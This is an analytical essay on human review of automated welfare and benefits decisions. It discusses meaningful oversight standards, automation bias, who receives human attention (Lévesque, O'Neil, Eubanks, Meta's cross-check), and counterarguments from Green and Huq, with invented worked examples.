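# Human Review of Automated Decisions About Poor People: Who Gets It, Whether It Works, and What Equal Oversight Would Require

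## How benefits decisions are automated and where a person can step in

Governments pay welfare benefits to people who meet conditions such as having a low income, having a disability or losing a job, and they have to check that each claimant qualifies. Officials once did this with paper files and interviews. Public agencies and their contractors now leave much of it to software, which compares claims with other records, applies eligibility rules, scores people for the risk of fraud and ranks them for help. Supporters expect lower costs and earlier, wider access to services. Critics object that poor people have their cases decided by software while people with money have theirs decided by a person.

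Whether the critics are right, and whether more human review would help, depends a good deal on what the software does at each point and what a person could still change there. Most of the argument concerns adverse decisions, those that refuse, cut, stop or reclaim a benefit, or that open an investigation.

### One claim, from form to appeal

Suppose that a warehouse worker whose hours change every week applies for income support. She is invented, but her route is a common one.

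The applicant starts with an online form. The software checks that every field has an entry and may reject the claim if one is blank. Refusing an eligible applicant over a missed step like this is called a procedural denial. A person could help her fill in the form or record information it has no box for. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a public consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how a civil servant might once have judged a family's finances in a conversation at their home. Agencies and applicants now depend on the form, and some people's circumstances are too complicated for it.

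The next step is data matching, in which software compares her answers with records from employers, banks, the tax office or the population register. Some systems use less obvious data. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes a system the Netherlands had by the mid-2000s that looked for fraud by comparing a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. Our claimant's declared income will probably differ from her employer's figures, because her pay varies and the two cover different weeks. A caseworker could resolve the difference with a phone call.

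Without the call, the software may turn the mismatch into a flag, which marks her case as suspicious or high-risk. Some systems produce a score instead, so that staff can start with the highest scores. A person could open the file at this stage, before her money is affected.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when they judge eligibility for benefits. Avola is a rules engine. Its makers turned the written law into code, and legal experts checked the result. The city assures residents in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say. The paper describes how this safeguard could fail if records are out of date. Avola would then apply the law to the wrong facts, and a caseworker who sees the tool as simply the law in another form would have little reason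 to look again. A legal adviser who took part in the study also worried that caseworkers short of time might avoid disagreeing with Avola when quality-assurance staff check whether each departure from its recommendation is justified.

The next step is to notify the recipient. Software can fill in the letter and change the payment in the same run. A person could make sure the letter gives the actual reason for the decision and tells the recipient how to respond, since she cannot contest an income figure she has never seen.

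The final stage is the appeal or complaint, where a person can still reverse the result, though perhaps after the claimant has gone weeks without money. In the city that de Troya and colleagues studied, a complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city kept no error figures for Avola, and an internal assessment described the errors as too marginal to count. Without figures, nobody can tell whether several complaints stem from separate mistakes or from a single fault in the code.

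### Rules, models and tools that select

An example of a fixed rule written as code is "if monthly income is above the limit, refuse". A caseworker who has the rule and the inputs can retrace the result and find any step that went wrong. Zajko considers such rules well suited to many kinds of eligibility screening.

Developers build a statistical model by giving a machine-learning program records of earlier claims and of what investigators concluded about them. The program finds combinations of features that went with fraud and uses them to score new claims. A caseworker can learn from the score how similar claims in the agency's files turned out, but not whether this claimant did anything wrong. Because nobody wrote the link between features and score by hand, there may be no single step for her to dispute. If investigators looked harder at one group, the files will contain more findings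 of fraud for that group, and Zajko describes how information gathered this way can justify still more surveillance of the same people. Agencies have used such models mainly to flag fraud and to estimate risk in child protection.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks agencies can generally organise human review well around rule-based software, but that it is harder with machine learning. That seems right about explaining decisions, but a rule that anyone can read may still be a bad rule, and it may be hard to make exceptions to it. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, draws on older research into frontline officials to argue that a caseworker could soften a rule for one family, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

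Rules don't necessarily rest on better evidence than models, either. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, questioned the tax administration about the software it uses to select returns for extra attention, and counted more than 100 tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Machine learning had shaped the criteria, or their weights, in only a small number. For 40 percent of the tools, the criteria came from "general experience", according to the authority's letter to the administration, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). The authority does not accept experience as an objective justification for treating people differently. These are tax tools, but a benefits agency could build its fraud flags in the same way. Zajko adds that people often call quite simple automation "AI", so the label is a poor guide to the kind of system a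 caseworker is dealing with.

Some tools make the decision themselves, and their output changes the payment. Others, called triage tools, only score or rank people so that staff know whom to investigate or help first. Both kinds can use either rules or a model.

A solely automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having considered the case. The usual alternative is a human in the loop, where a person must approve or make the decision after seeing the software's output. The boundary between the two is not always clear. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but that largely follow a system's recommendation. Similarly, the EU's highest court has ruled that a decision based mainly on an automated score can count as automated even if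 a person takes the final step, according to a letter published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025).

Selecting people for a check can also harm them before any decision is made. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers a light, routine check after a flag, and the extra time it takes, to be normally minor. It takes a different view when an agency stores the flag or shares it with other bodies, or when the same people are selected year after year. It gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high medical deductions, whom a selection rule might flag every time because of their illness.

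### A worked example

The following figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. An agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong, whether through fraud or honest mistake. Its tool flags 60 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
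| All claims | 6,100 | 93,900 | 100,000 |

Only 1,200 of the 6,100 flags are right, or about 20 percent. The other 4,900 are false positives, flags against people who were entitled to what they claimed. The tool flags only 5 percent of correct claims, but there are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so the false flags still outnumber the right ones. If 10,000 claims were wrong instead of 2,000, the same tool would produce 6,000 right flags and 4,500 false ones, making 57 percent of its flags right.

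The invented tool does help staff find wrong claims. Its 6,100 flags lead them to 1,200, while they would expect to find about 122 among 6,100 claims drawn at random. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens demands this comparison, saying that an agency should be able to show that its selection turns up more violations than random checks alone would. The tool easily passes as a way to decide where staff look first, but it would be a dreadful way to decide who loses a benefit, since it would be wrong about four of every five people it flags.

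So the effect of its errors depends on what the agency does with a flag. If one agency stops payment as soon as a flag appears, 4,900 people lose money they were entitled to, and each of them has to notice, work out why and appeal. If one in ten appeals and every appeal succeeds, 4,410 people still go without. Suppose a second agency buys the same tool but keeps paying while a caseworker spends half an hour on each flag. The reviews take 3,050 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time staff. If they do the work well, the false positives cost the agency two salaries, and most claimants lose only the time a phone call takes.

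Dedyaev treats who bears the burden of false positives as the central question about any welfare algorithm. He classes a system as oriented to support if the state bears it, and to control if recipients do. He chose the six American state and county systems he traced to reconstruct a mechanism, not to represent the field, so we cannot infer from his study how common either arrangement is. The distinction itself hardly depends on these cases, because it follows from the table.

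A third possibility is that an agency has a caseworker formally review every case, but the caseworker confirms nearly every flag. If staff confirm 95 percent of the flags, they clear 305 people. Even if all 305 were entitled to their benefits, at least 4,595 other entitled people would still face an adverse decision.

### What makes review meaningful

People do approve too much, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists, including experienced ones, read mammograms much less accurately when an AI system's suggestion was wrong. Screen design can make this worse. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a risk score in red may suggest guilt, and that whatever a reviewer sees first, such as the words "potential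 fraudster", tends to anchor her conclusions.

Meaningful human review therefore means review by someone with the authority, information, time and skill to reach a different result. The EDPS, following academic work by Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions: the reviewer must have a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the software's recommendation, and intentions that fit the job. The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. In a letter to the tax administration that August, it wrote that human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences.

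In practice, a reviewer first needs information beyond the data that the tool used. Without it, they can do little more than repeat the calculation. In the Dutch draft's two examples, a reviewer might notice that a misplaced comma has produced an absurdly high amount, or that an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. For the warehouse worker, the missing fact is that her hours vary, and the reviewer must be free to ask her about them and use the answer. However, the authority notes that claimants may find a request for more information burdensome, and that an inquiry can itself affect them seriously.

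The reviewer also has to understand the benefit rules and, at least in outline, how the tool gets its results. A good quick check from the Dutch draft is to ask whether this person could make the decision without the algorithm. The EDPS recommends that training include cases in which the system failed, because research has found that exposure to failures reduces automation bias. Explanations attached to each output are less certain to help, because they can prompt closer scrutiny, but a simple and plausible one can also make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

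Neither the Dutch authority nor the EDPS sets a minimum number of minutes per case. The Dutch authority warns that time pressure can weaken a review so much that the decision counts as solely automated, and its draft specifically mentions daily quotas. A formal right to override may also have little effect in practice. A caseworker may expect trouble if she overrides a flag that later proves correct, while nobody asks her to account for the flags she approved. The Dutch draft advises against punishing reviewers for mistakes, and the EDPS thinks staff can use their freedom to override only if they do not fear the consequences.

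Intentions are the hardest condition to check. A reviewer with enough time and a full file may still lean towards refusal if her managers measure her by money recovered. The EDPS reports a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Benefits staff have different employers and pressures, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume discretion will favour the claimant.

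The two bodies' standards also differ. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions. The Dutch test depends on whose judgement settles the matter, so a reviewer could pass it while making decisions worse. The Dutch authority acknowledges this risk, noting that people have their own biases and that some distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are (algorithmic aversion). An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers improve decisions has to measure their effect.

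Several methods make that possible. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's output, so that the agency can compare the two. Managers can mix randomly chosen unflagged claims in with the flagged ones, so that reviewers can't assume every claim is suspect. A second reviewer can judge the case without knowing what the first one decided. The final Dutch guidance also expects organisations to monitor how often staff override the tool, according to a policy tracker's summary, Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An override rate means little unless the tool's accuracy is also known. Staff who confirm 95 percent of flags may be doing good work if nearly all the flags are right, but the same rate would show that the review had failed with the invented tool, where one flag in five is right.

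Agencies with very large caseloads sometimes have people check only a sample of the decisions. The EDPS accepts this as practical but warns that the check comes after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in claimants' cases outside the sample may go unnoticed.

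## The claim that human attention goes to the better-off

The argument over benefits software is part of a wider one about who gets human attention. In that argument's best-known line, Cathy O'Neil writes in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that the privileged are "processed more by people, the masses by machines". O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, attributes this largely to cost, since scoring models are cheap and suit organisations that handle people in bulk. In a passage quoted in Time's *This Mathematician Says Big Data Is Causing a 'Silent Financial Crisis'* (2016), she says that elite law firms and exclusive private schools rely on recommendations and face-to-face interviews far more than fast-food chains and poor urban school districts do.

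In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that everyone now lives with data systems, but the most invasive and punitive ones are aimed at poor and working-class people. She calls the result a "digital poorhouse", which she pictures as a web of sensors and records that gets denser the less money a person has. But at a talk described in Harvard Law School's *Algorithms and their unintended consequences for the poor*, she said that automated tools could improve public assistance.

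Eubanks also argues that new tools reach the poor first. In a 2014 essay she recalled a young mother on welfare whose caseworker used her electronic benefit card records to go through her grocery shopping item by item. The woman told Eubanks that poor women were the test subjects for surveillance technology and that Eubanks would be next.

In that story, the technology gave a caseworker more to look at, and the mother got plenty of human attention she did not want. So the claim must be that poor people get less meaningful human review, not simply that they see fewer officials.

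### Whom automation spares

Maroussia Lévesque's *Analog Privilege*, a 2024 law review article, starts with the better-off. She argues that researchers had written a great deal about whom automated systems harm but much less about whom they spare. She defines analog privilege as "the unearned ability to bypass AI, and instead benefit from personalized human treatment". She uses "AI" interchangeably with "automation", and "treatment" includes decisions about jobs, parole and mortgages, conversations with customer service agents, and medical care.

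In Lévesque's view, bypassing AI has some value because automated systems reduce people to a few markers, tie their prospects to past data and monitor them intrusively. But some systems are useful to the people in them, so she separates beneficial systems, which save people trouble, from detrimental ones, which mainly investigate and punish. She then asks whether a person is inside or outside the system, and whether by choice. The table lists her four categories, with an example of each.

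| | Beneficial system | Detrimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Voluntary, a sign of power: a frequent flyer pays for faster border checks by facial recognition | Involuntary, a sign of vulnerability: a low-income family gets a risk score for child mistreatment |
| Exclusion | Involuntary, a sign of vulnerability: a person without internet access cannot use an online service | Voluntary, a sign of power: a richer family pays a private therapist and stays out of the data |

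Her article is mostly about people choosing to stay out of harmful systems. The example of the two families comes from a parent's account of American child welfare services. Some predictive systems count a family's use of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, for mental health care as a warning sign. A family that pays privately to treat the same condition is not flagged for it.

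The richer family's advantage is that it escapes scrutiny, so there is no case for anyone to review. This may help the family more than a good reviewer would, but evidence that rich people escape scrutiny doesn't show that they get better human review once an institution suspects them.

Lévesque gives two main reasons for studying people who are exempt from AI. First, their exemption is easy to overlook, so an account of harms alone understates the inequality. Second, she argues that resentment and polarisation grow when people believe elites live by different rules. She also quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks harmful technologies are used first on prisoners, children and migrants because people with money and connections would complain loudly enough to stop them. If he is right, exempting influential people also removes the complaints most likely to get a bad system fixed.

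Doctorow, like the mother in Eubanks's essay, expects the tools to spread up the social scale until they reach everyone. In *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)* (2024), a shorter version of her argument, Lévesque expects them to stop short of the top. Software that monitors productivity has already spread from warehouses to offices, but she doubts it will reach chief executives, whose employers judge them on vaguer qualities such as leadership. The rich would be exempt for a few years under Doctorow's forecast and indefinitely under Lévesque's.

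In the table, elites show power both when they use AI and when they avoid it. Almost anything rich people do could therefore count as privilege, unless someone first establishes that a system is bad for the people subject to it. Lévesque partly addresses this problem by saying that we should compare an automated system with the human process it replaced, which may have been less fair or less accurate. But that comparison has to come before calling anything a privilege, and its result may differ from system to system.

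### Meta's cross-check programme

Lévesque's most detailed evidence on human review comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published an opinion on the subject in December 2022. Meta had told the Board that it was trying to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. The Board pointed out that even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. According to Lévesque, software probably made most of the decisions, and the outsourced moderators who handled some of the others had between 30 and 150 seconds for each post.

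Meta explains in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built cross-check to prevent over-enforcement, including action against posts that broke no rule. After an initial finding that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta would normally remove it at once. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while staff looked at it again, sometimes through four levels of review. These reviewers could apply exceptions and consider context, which ordinary moderators mostly could not do. A decision took more than five days on average.

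Lévesque puts the listed accounts at less than 0.25 percent of active users in 2020. They included Senator Elizabeth Warren, Donald Trump and the Brazilian footballer Neymar. None of them had to pay for a place. Internal documents show that Meta enrolled newsworthy, influential or popular users to avoid "PR fires", and the Board found that it chose them largely for business reasons. Journalists and civil society groups had a less clear path to being listed. Status can therefore secure review without payment, although Meta often had a financial interest. The eligible groups included advertisers, and Neymar had an exclusive streaming deal with the company.

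Much of the advantage came from the delay, because posts stayed up while they waited for review. A welfare agency that keeps paying while a caseworker checks a flag gives its claimants the same protection, and they would value it at least as much as a celebrity does. At Meta, however, up to 90 percent of the queue went unreviewed, according to internal documents that Lévesque cites, and those posts stayed up. When Neymar posted sexual images without the consent of the person shown, users viewed them more than 56 million times before Meta took them down. Many listed users therefore benefited more from the lack of review than from careful human judgement. Meta also did not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its usual ones.

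Cross-check also fits awkwardly in Lévesque's own table. She describes the privilege as a voluntary exit, but Meta chose the users and did not tell them they were on a list.

The Board wanted Meta to publish clear criteria and let users who met them apply. Meta refused to take applications, saying bad actors would exploit the process, but agreed to explore nominations from civil society groups. In April 2024, Meta renamed the part of the programme that used lists of users "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review".

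Personal connections can secure human attention as well as a place on a list can. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed the threats together only after she complained to employees she knew, and it then closed the account permanently. Some of the more than 750 public comments on the case came from banned users who had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises round-the-clock support from an agent. They wrote that they still could not get meaningful help. People who write to the Board are likely to be those whom support has failed, so the comments can't be used to estimate how often paying works, but they do show that a paid-for human may lack the authority to change anything.

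The advantage of human review over automated review has also become less certain. In 2024 Lévesque thought people were probably more accurate than software at moderating content, partly because Meta had people check the software's decisions and not the reverse. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Meta had given AI more power over bans and appeals and laid off thousands of staff, including some who did that work. Meta's spokesman said the new tools made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10 percent more violations.

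Even when the average error rate falls, some people cannot get anyone to review a mistake. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff, without success until the *New York Times* intervened. Meta said its older tools had made the mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company will concentrate human expertise on the most sensitive and difficult areas. That would be a sensible use of scarce reviewers, provided Meta judges sensitivity by the case and not by the user's importance.

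### The fraud double standard

In *Code and Consequences* (2026), Michele Gilman, a law professor who directs a legal clinic in Baltimore, objects to what she calls the fraud double standard. She argues that American governments pursue benefit recipients hard over small sums but make much less effort to pursue rich people and companies that cheat the state of large ones.

Gilman's main comparison is with tax. She cites estimates that the federal government fails to collect between $600 billion and $1 trillion in income tax each year, and that the highest-income taxpayers and largest corporations account for more than 70 percent of the shortfall. The shortfall includes underpayment and unfiled returns, so not all of it is fraud. Yet staffing at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had fallen by 32 percent since 1995 while the economy had grown by 76 percent. California can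 charge a welfare recipient with a felony over $400 in undue benefits. Gilman contrasts this with Maximus, a contractor that settled a federal prosecution for false Medicaid claims and later won contracts to fight Medicaid fraud.

Gilman's most striking figure is also her least reliable. She quotes a report by Newstrom and Block that puts an average American taxpayer's odds of punishment for fraud at about 1 in 443,000 and a California benefit recipient's at 1 in 117, which would make the recipient nearly 3,800 times as likely to be punished. But this compares the whole country with one state, and "punished" could mean a court sentence in one case and a loss of benefits in the other. The ratio is weak evidence until it is clear what each figure counts. Gilman's claim about unequal effort does not depend on it.

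Her evidence concerns who faces investigation and punishment, which is the work of human investigators and prosecutors. It doesn't show that a rich suspect gets a more careful hearing than a poor one. Combined with the other arguments, though, it suggests that poor people are more likely to come under suspicion and less likely to have someone with the power to help hear their side before an adverse decision takes effect. This is a more exact claim than O'Neil's.

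### What would count as evidence

Writers who make the claim sometimes call human attention a luxury. Lévesque does so in her introduction, and later says that a human lawyer is a necessity. The two statements are compatible if "luxury" is meant in the economic sense of a good on which people spend a larger share of their income as their income rises.

Suppose a household's income doubles from $30,000 to $60,000. If its spending on lawyers and other advisers rises from $300 to $900, the share of income it spends on them rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, and advice is a luxury for that household. If the spending rises only to $450, the household buys more advice than before, but the share falls to 0.75 percent, so advice is not a luxury. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage change in spending divided by the percentage change in income. It is 2 in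 the first case and 0.5 in the second. Anything above 1 counts as a luxury in this sense, even though a poor household may badly need a lawyer it cannot afford.

This definition is of limited use for public benefits because a claimant cannot lawfully buy a caseworker's time. Three looser readings are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

**People pay for a human.** Household spending surveys could show whether richer people spend a larger share of their income on lawyers, tax advisers, private therapists and paid customer support. Researchers would also have to show that the hired person changes outcomes, since an adviser outside an agency can press for a review but can't decide it. It also matters what help people would have without software. In Washington, D.C., according to Lévesque, 95 percent of landlords have a lawyer and 90 percent of tenants do not. Legal software might leave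 those tenants worse off than their landlords but better off than they are now, with no help.

**Institutions give human review to clients they value.** The best evidence would be an institution's own rules on who gets extra review, or a comparison of similar cases in which only the client's importance differs. Cross-check provides such evidence for Meta. It is little guide to welfare agencies, which have less reason to please claimants because claimants can't go elsewhere. A welfare agency might still move faster when a politician or a newspaper asks about a case, and its records could show whether it does.

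**Governments build programmes for the poor with fewer people.** This reading bears most directly on benefits. To test it, researchers would compare programmes for poor people with programmes that the same government runs for the better-off, such as tax relief. They would measure the staff per case, the time staff spend on each case and the share of decisions that are solely automated. They would also have to adjust for the number and difficulty of cases, because O'Neil's argument about bulk implies that any very large programme will be automated. Gilman reports that Michigan's software accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud without any human involvement. That was a terrible way to treat claimants, but it doesn't show that the state gave richer people more human attention elsewhere.

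Lévesque concedes that the divide may cut across class lines. Her examples of people whom automation may disadvantage include a middle-class family using legal software to fight an eviction and a lawyer hoping for partnership whose firm monitors his productivity. Someone rich enough to stay out of the welfare system's data may still not be famous enough to escape automated moderation on Facebook. O'Neil's "masses" would include all these people. If a middle-income taxpayer and a benefit claimant face the same software and have the same poor chance of reaching a person, the divide is between a small elite and everyone else. To show that poverty itself makes a difference, researchers have to compare poor people with middle-income people, not only with senators and footballers.

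## Three views that dispute the claim or its remedy

Even if researchers made that comparison and found that agencies give poor people less meaningful review than middle-income people, it wouldn't follow that agencies should add more human reviewers. Reviewers are scarce, and perhaps they should handle the cases where the most money is at stake. They may also be bad at the job. And good software may serve poor people better than another official would.

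### Review should follow the stakes

If agencies had to review every decision with the staff they have now, caseworkers would have less time for the other people waiting, who are mostly poor too, and the queues would grow. In the median state, 21.9 percent of new Medicaid applicants waited more than 30 days for a decision in the first quarter of 2026, up from 17.8 percent a year earlier, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026). In North Dakota the share was 69.3 percent.

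Agencies also have to protect public money. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported that in fiscal 2025, states' overpayments and underpayments came to 10.62 percent of benefits in SNAP, the American food-aid programme once known as food stamps. The television station FOX 4 (2026) reported the total as $10.1 billion. Perhaps little of this was fraud, and USDA (2025) said the previous year's rate did not measure fraud. But from October 2027, unless Congress delays the change, a state with an error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay at least 5 percent of its SNAP benefit costs. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid this cost, so claimants also have an interest in accurate payments.

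The simplest way to ration review is to compare its cost with its expected saving. The expected saving is the chance that the decision is wrong, times the share of errors that reviewers catch, times the size of the error. In this invented example, 5 percent of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, and a review costs $50.

| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
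| Monthly income | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss if the decision is wrong | $300 | $6,000 |
| Loss as a share of a month's income | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Expected saving from review | $12 | $240 |
| Cost of review | $50 | $50 |
| Worth reviewing in dollars? | No | Yes |

Under this test, an agency would review a decision only if more than $1,250 were at stake. But a dollar matters more to a poorer person. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. On this measure, the poorer household loses ln(1,000) − ln(700), or about 0.357, and the richer household loses the same amount, ln(20,000) − ln(14,000). Yet an agency that counts in dollars would review only the richer household's case. If the $300 was the rent, the poorer household may well suffer more.

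A defender of the dollar test can answer that the poorer household would rather have the $50 than the review. On the same logarithmic scale, $50 is worth about 0.049 to that household, while a 4 percent chance of avoiding the loss is worth 0.014. The richer household would prefer the review. So equal harm doesn't make equal review a good use of money, even for someone who cares a great deal about poor people.

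I find no fault in that arithmetic, but two of its assumptions rarely hold.

An agency that skips a $50 review does not send the $50 to the household. And an error rate of 5 percent may describe an agency's decisions as a whole, but not its fraud flags. Four in five flags from the invented tool described earlier were false. If the agency stopped payment on each flag, a $50 review would save an expected 0.8 × 0.8 × $300, or $192. For a $300 loss, review pays for itself once about 21 percent of decisions are wrong. The argument from stakes is therefore a strong reason not to review every decision, but a weak reason not to check flags before stopping payment.

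Review may also cost much less than $50. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how states might choose SNAP cases for a second look before paying. A statistical risk score tells staff which cases to open, but they have to find the errors themselves. He assumed that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and that staff correct the errors there half the time. With AI flags, software scans the file and identifies a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. He assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80 percent of flags are right, and that staff correct 80 percent of the real errors they check. At his labour cost of $40 an hour, searching one part of a case costs $6.67 and checking a flag costs $3.33.

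The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6 percent or more. Risk scores alone brought 25 below that threshold, and combining them with AI flags brought 26 below it. AI flags alone did so in only 19, partly because software can't detect a job that the applicant never mentioned. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this reliably. If it can, it would be worthwhile for a person to review even small errors.

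But a state trying to lower its error rate has little reason to look for wrongful refusals. Auditors calculate the rate from households that receive SNAP, so it leaves out families that caseworkers wrongly turned away. They also ignore payment errors of $56 or less, though $56 is more than 5 percent of income for a household living on $1,000 a month. Even the Mathews balancing test, which American courts use to decide how much procedure the state owes someone, weighs the claimant's interest as well as the government's costs.

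### Oversight may protect the tool

Who gets human review matters only if reviewers catch errors. Ben Green doubts that they reliably do in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, of which twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

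An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the output. Some of these laws let people ask for a human review, but only after the decision has harmed them, and many people lack the knowledge or means to ask. Even reviewers with discretion to overrule software are bad at telling when it is wrong. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

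The usual improvements don't reliably solve this either. Explanations can backfire, and Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. He thinks the job itself is the problem. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction.

Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad tool easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again, so long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should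 have asked whether the tool was good enough for that purpose.

Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to use the system. A benefits agency could likewise blame a caseworker who had a few minutes to review each flag and no say in buying the software.

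Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before adopting it. The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the tool is. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, public testing has shown the tool to be trustworthy. Green does not want software to run without human oversight.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
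|---|---|---|
| Tool is not trustworthy | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Tool is trustworthy | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

Checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit would usually go on the left of this table, and judging whether she had a good reason to miss an appointment would go on the right. If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

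The main reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns people second-guessing a prediction, whereas a caseworker who can phone the claimant may learn facts missing from the software's data, such as the warehouse worker's irregular hours. Green also acknowledges an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, so human review does not always fail.

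His alternative also has a political weakness. An elected council may approve a harsh fraud tool because voters like it and expect it to be used on other people. Institutional review could keep bad tools out, but a council's approval can't restore the benefit of a family whose records were wrong, so claimants would still need a way to correct mistakes made by approved tools.

### Machines may serve poor people better

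The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds no general justification for a legal right to have a person make the decision. He notes that American law promises only a process with an acceptable overall risk of error, not a correct result for everyone. Where people and machine-learning tools can do the same task, he thinks the tools will often make fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, and in those cases requiring a person would lead to more mistakes. For example, in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes after community pressure and returned to human judgement, which found far fewer.

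Someone might want to take part in a decision even if taking part makes no difference to the result. Huq doubts that this interest can support a general right, partly because existing law seldom protects personal participation for its own sake. Even criminal defendants usually act through a lawyer. He also doubts that people are entitled to a decision based only on evidence about them as individuals, since governments rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations.

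Huq takes automation bias and the power of large institutions more seriously, but thinks an individual right is a poor response to them because it relies on scattered and often vulnerable people to invoke it, whereas regular audits would cover everyone. He would still not use machines for decisions where the data are inadequate, there is nothing measurable to predict, or someone has to make a moral judgement.

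He tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The machine would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards of performance and respect due process, privacy and equality. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean, for example, that about 20 percent of the cases a tool scores at 20 percent turn out as predicted. Calibration in that sense would not be enough, because the invented fraud tool could accurately score every flagged case at 20 percent and still give no basis for stopping anyone's payment.

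Huq retells a story from O'Neil that is awkward for his view. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. She needed someone who could find out that the record was wrong and act on it. A lower error rate across the population would not have helped her.

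Human attention has often harmed poor people. In the 1960s, American welfare officials searched mothers' homes for signs of a man living there. Alameda County, California, dismissed a social worker, Benny Parrish, for refusing to join its early-morning raids, and the state's supreme court sided with him in 1967. Alabama cut off aid to children whose mother had a relationship with a man, even one with no duty to support them, until the US Supreme Court struck down the rule in *King v. Smith* (1968). Black families bore much of the burden of these policies. Huq suggests that an algorithmic interface might spare welfare recipients some of the stigma of dealing with officials.

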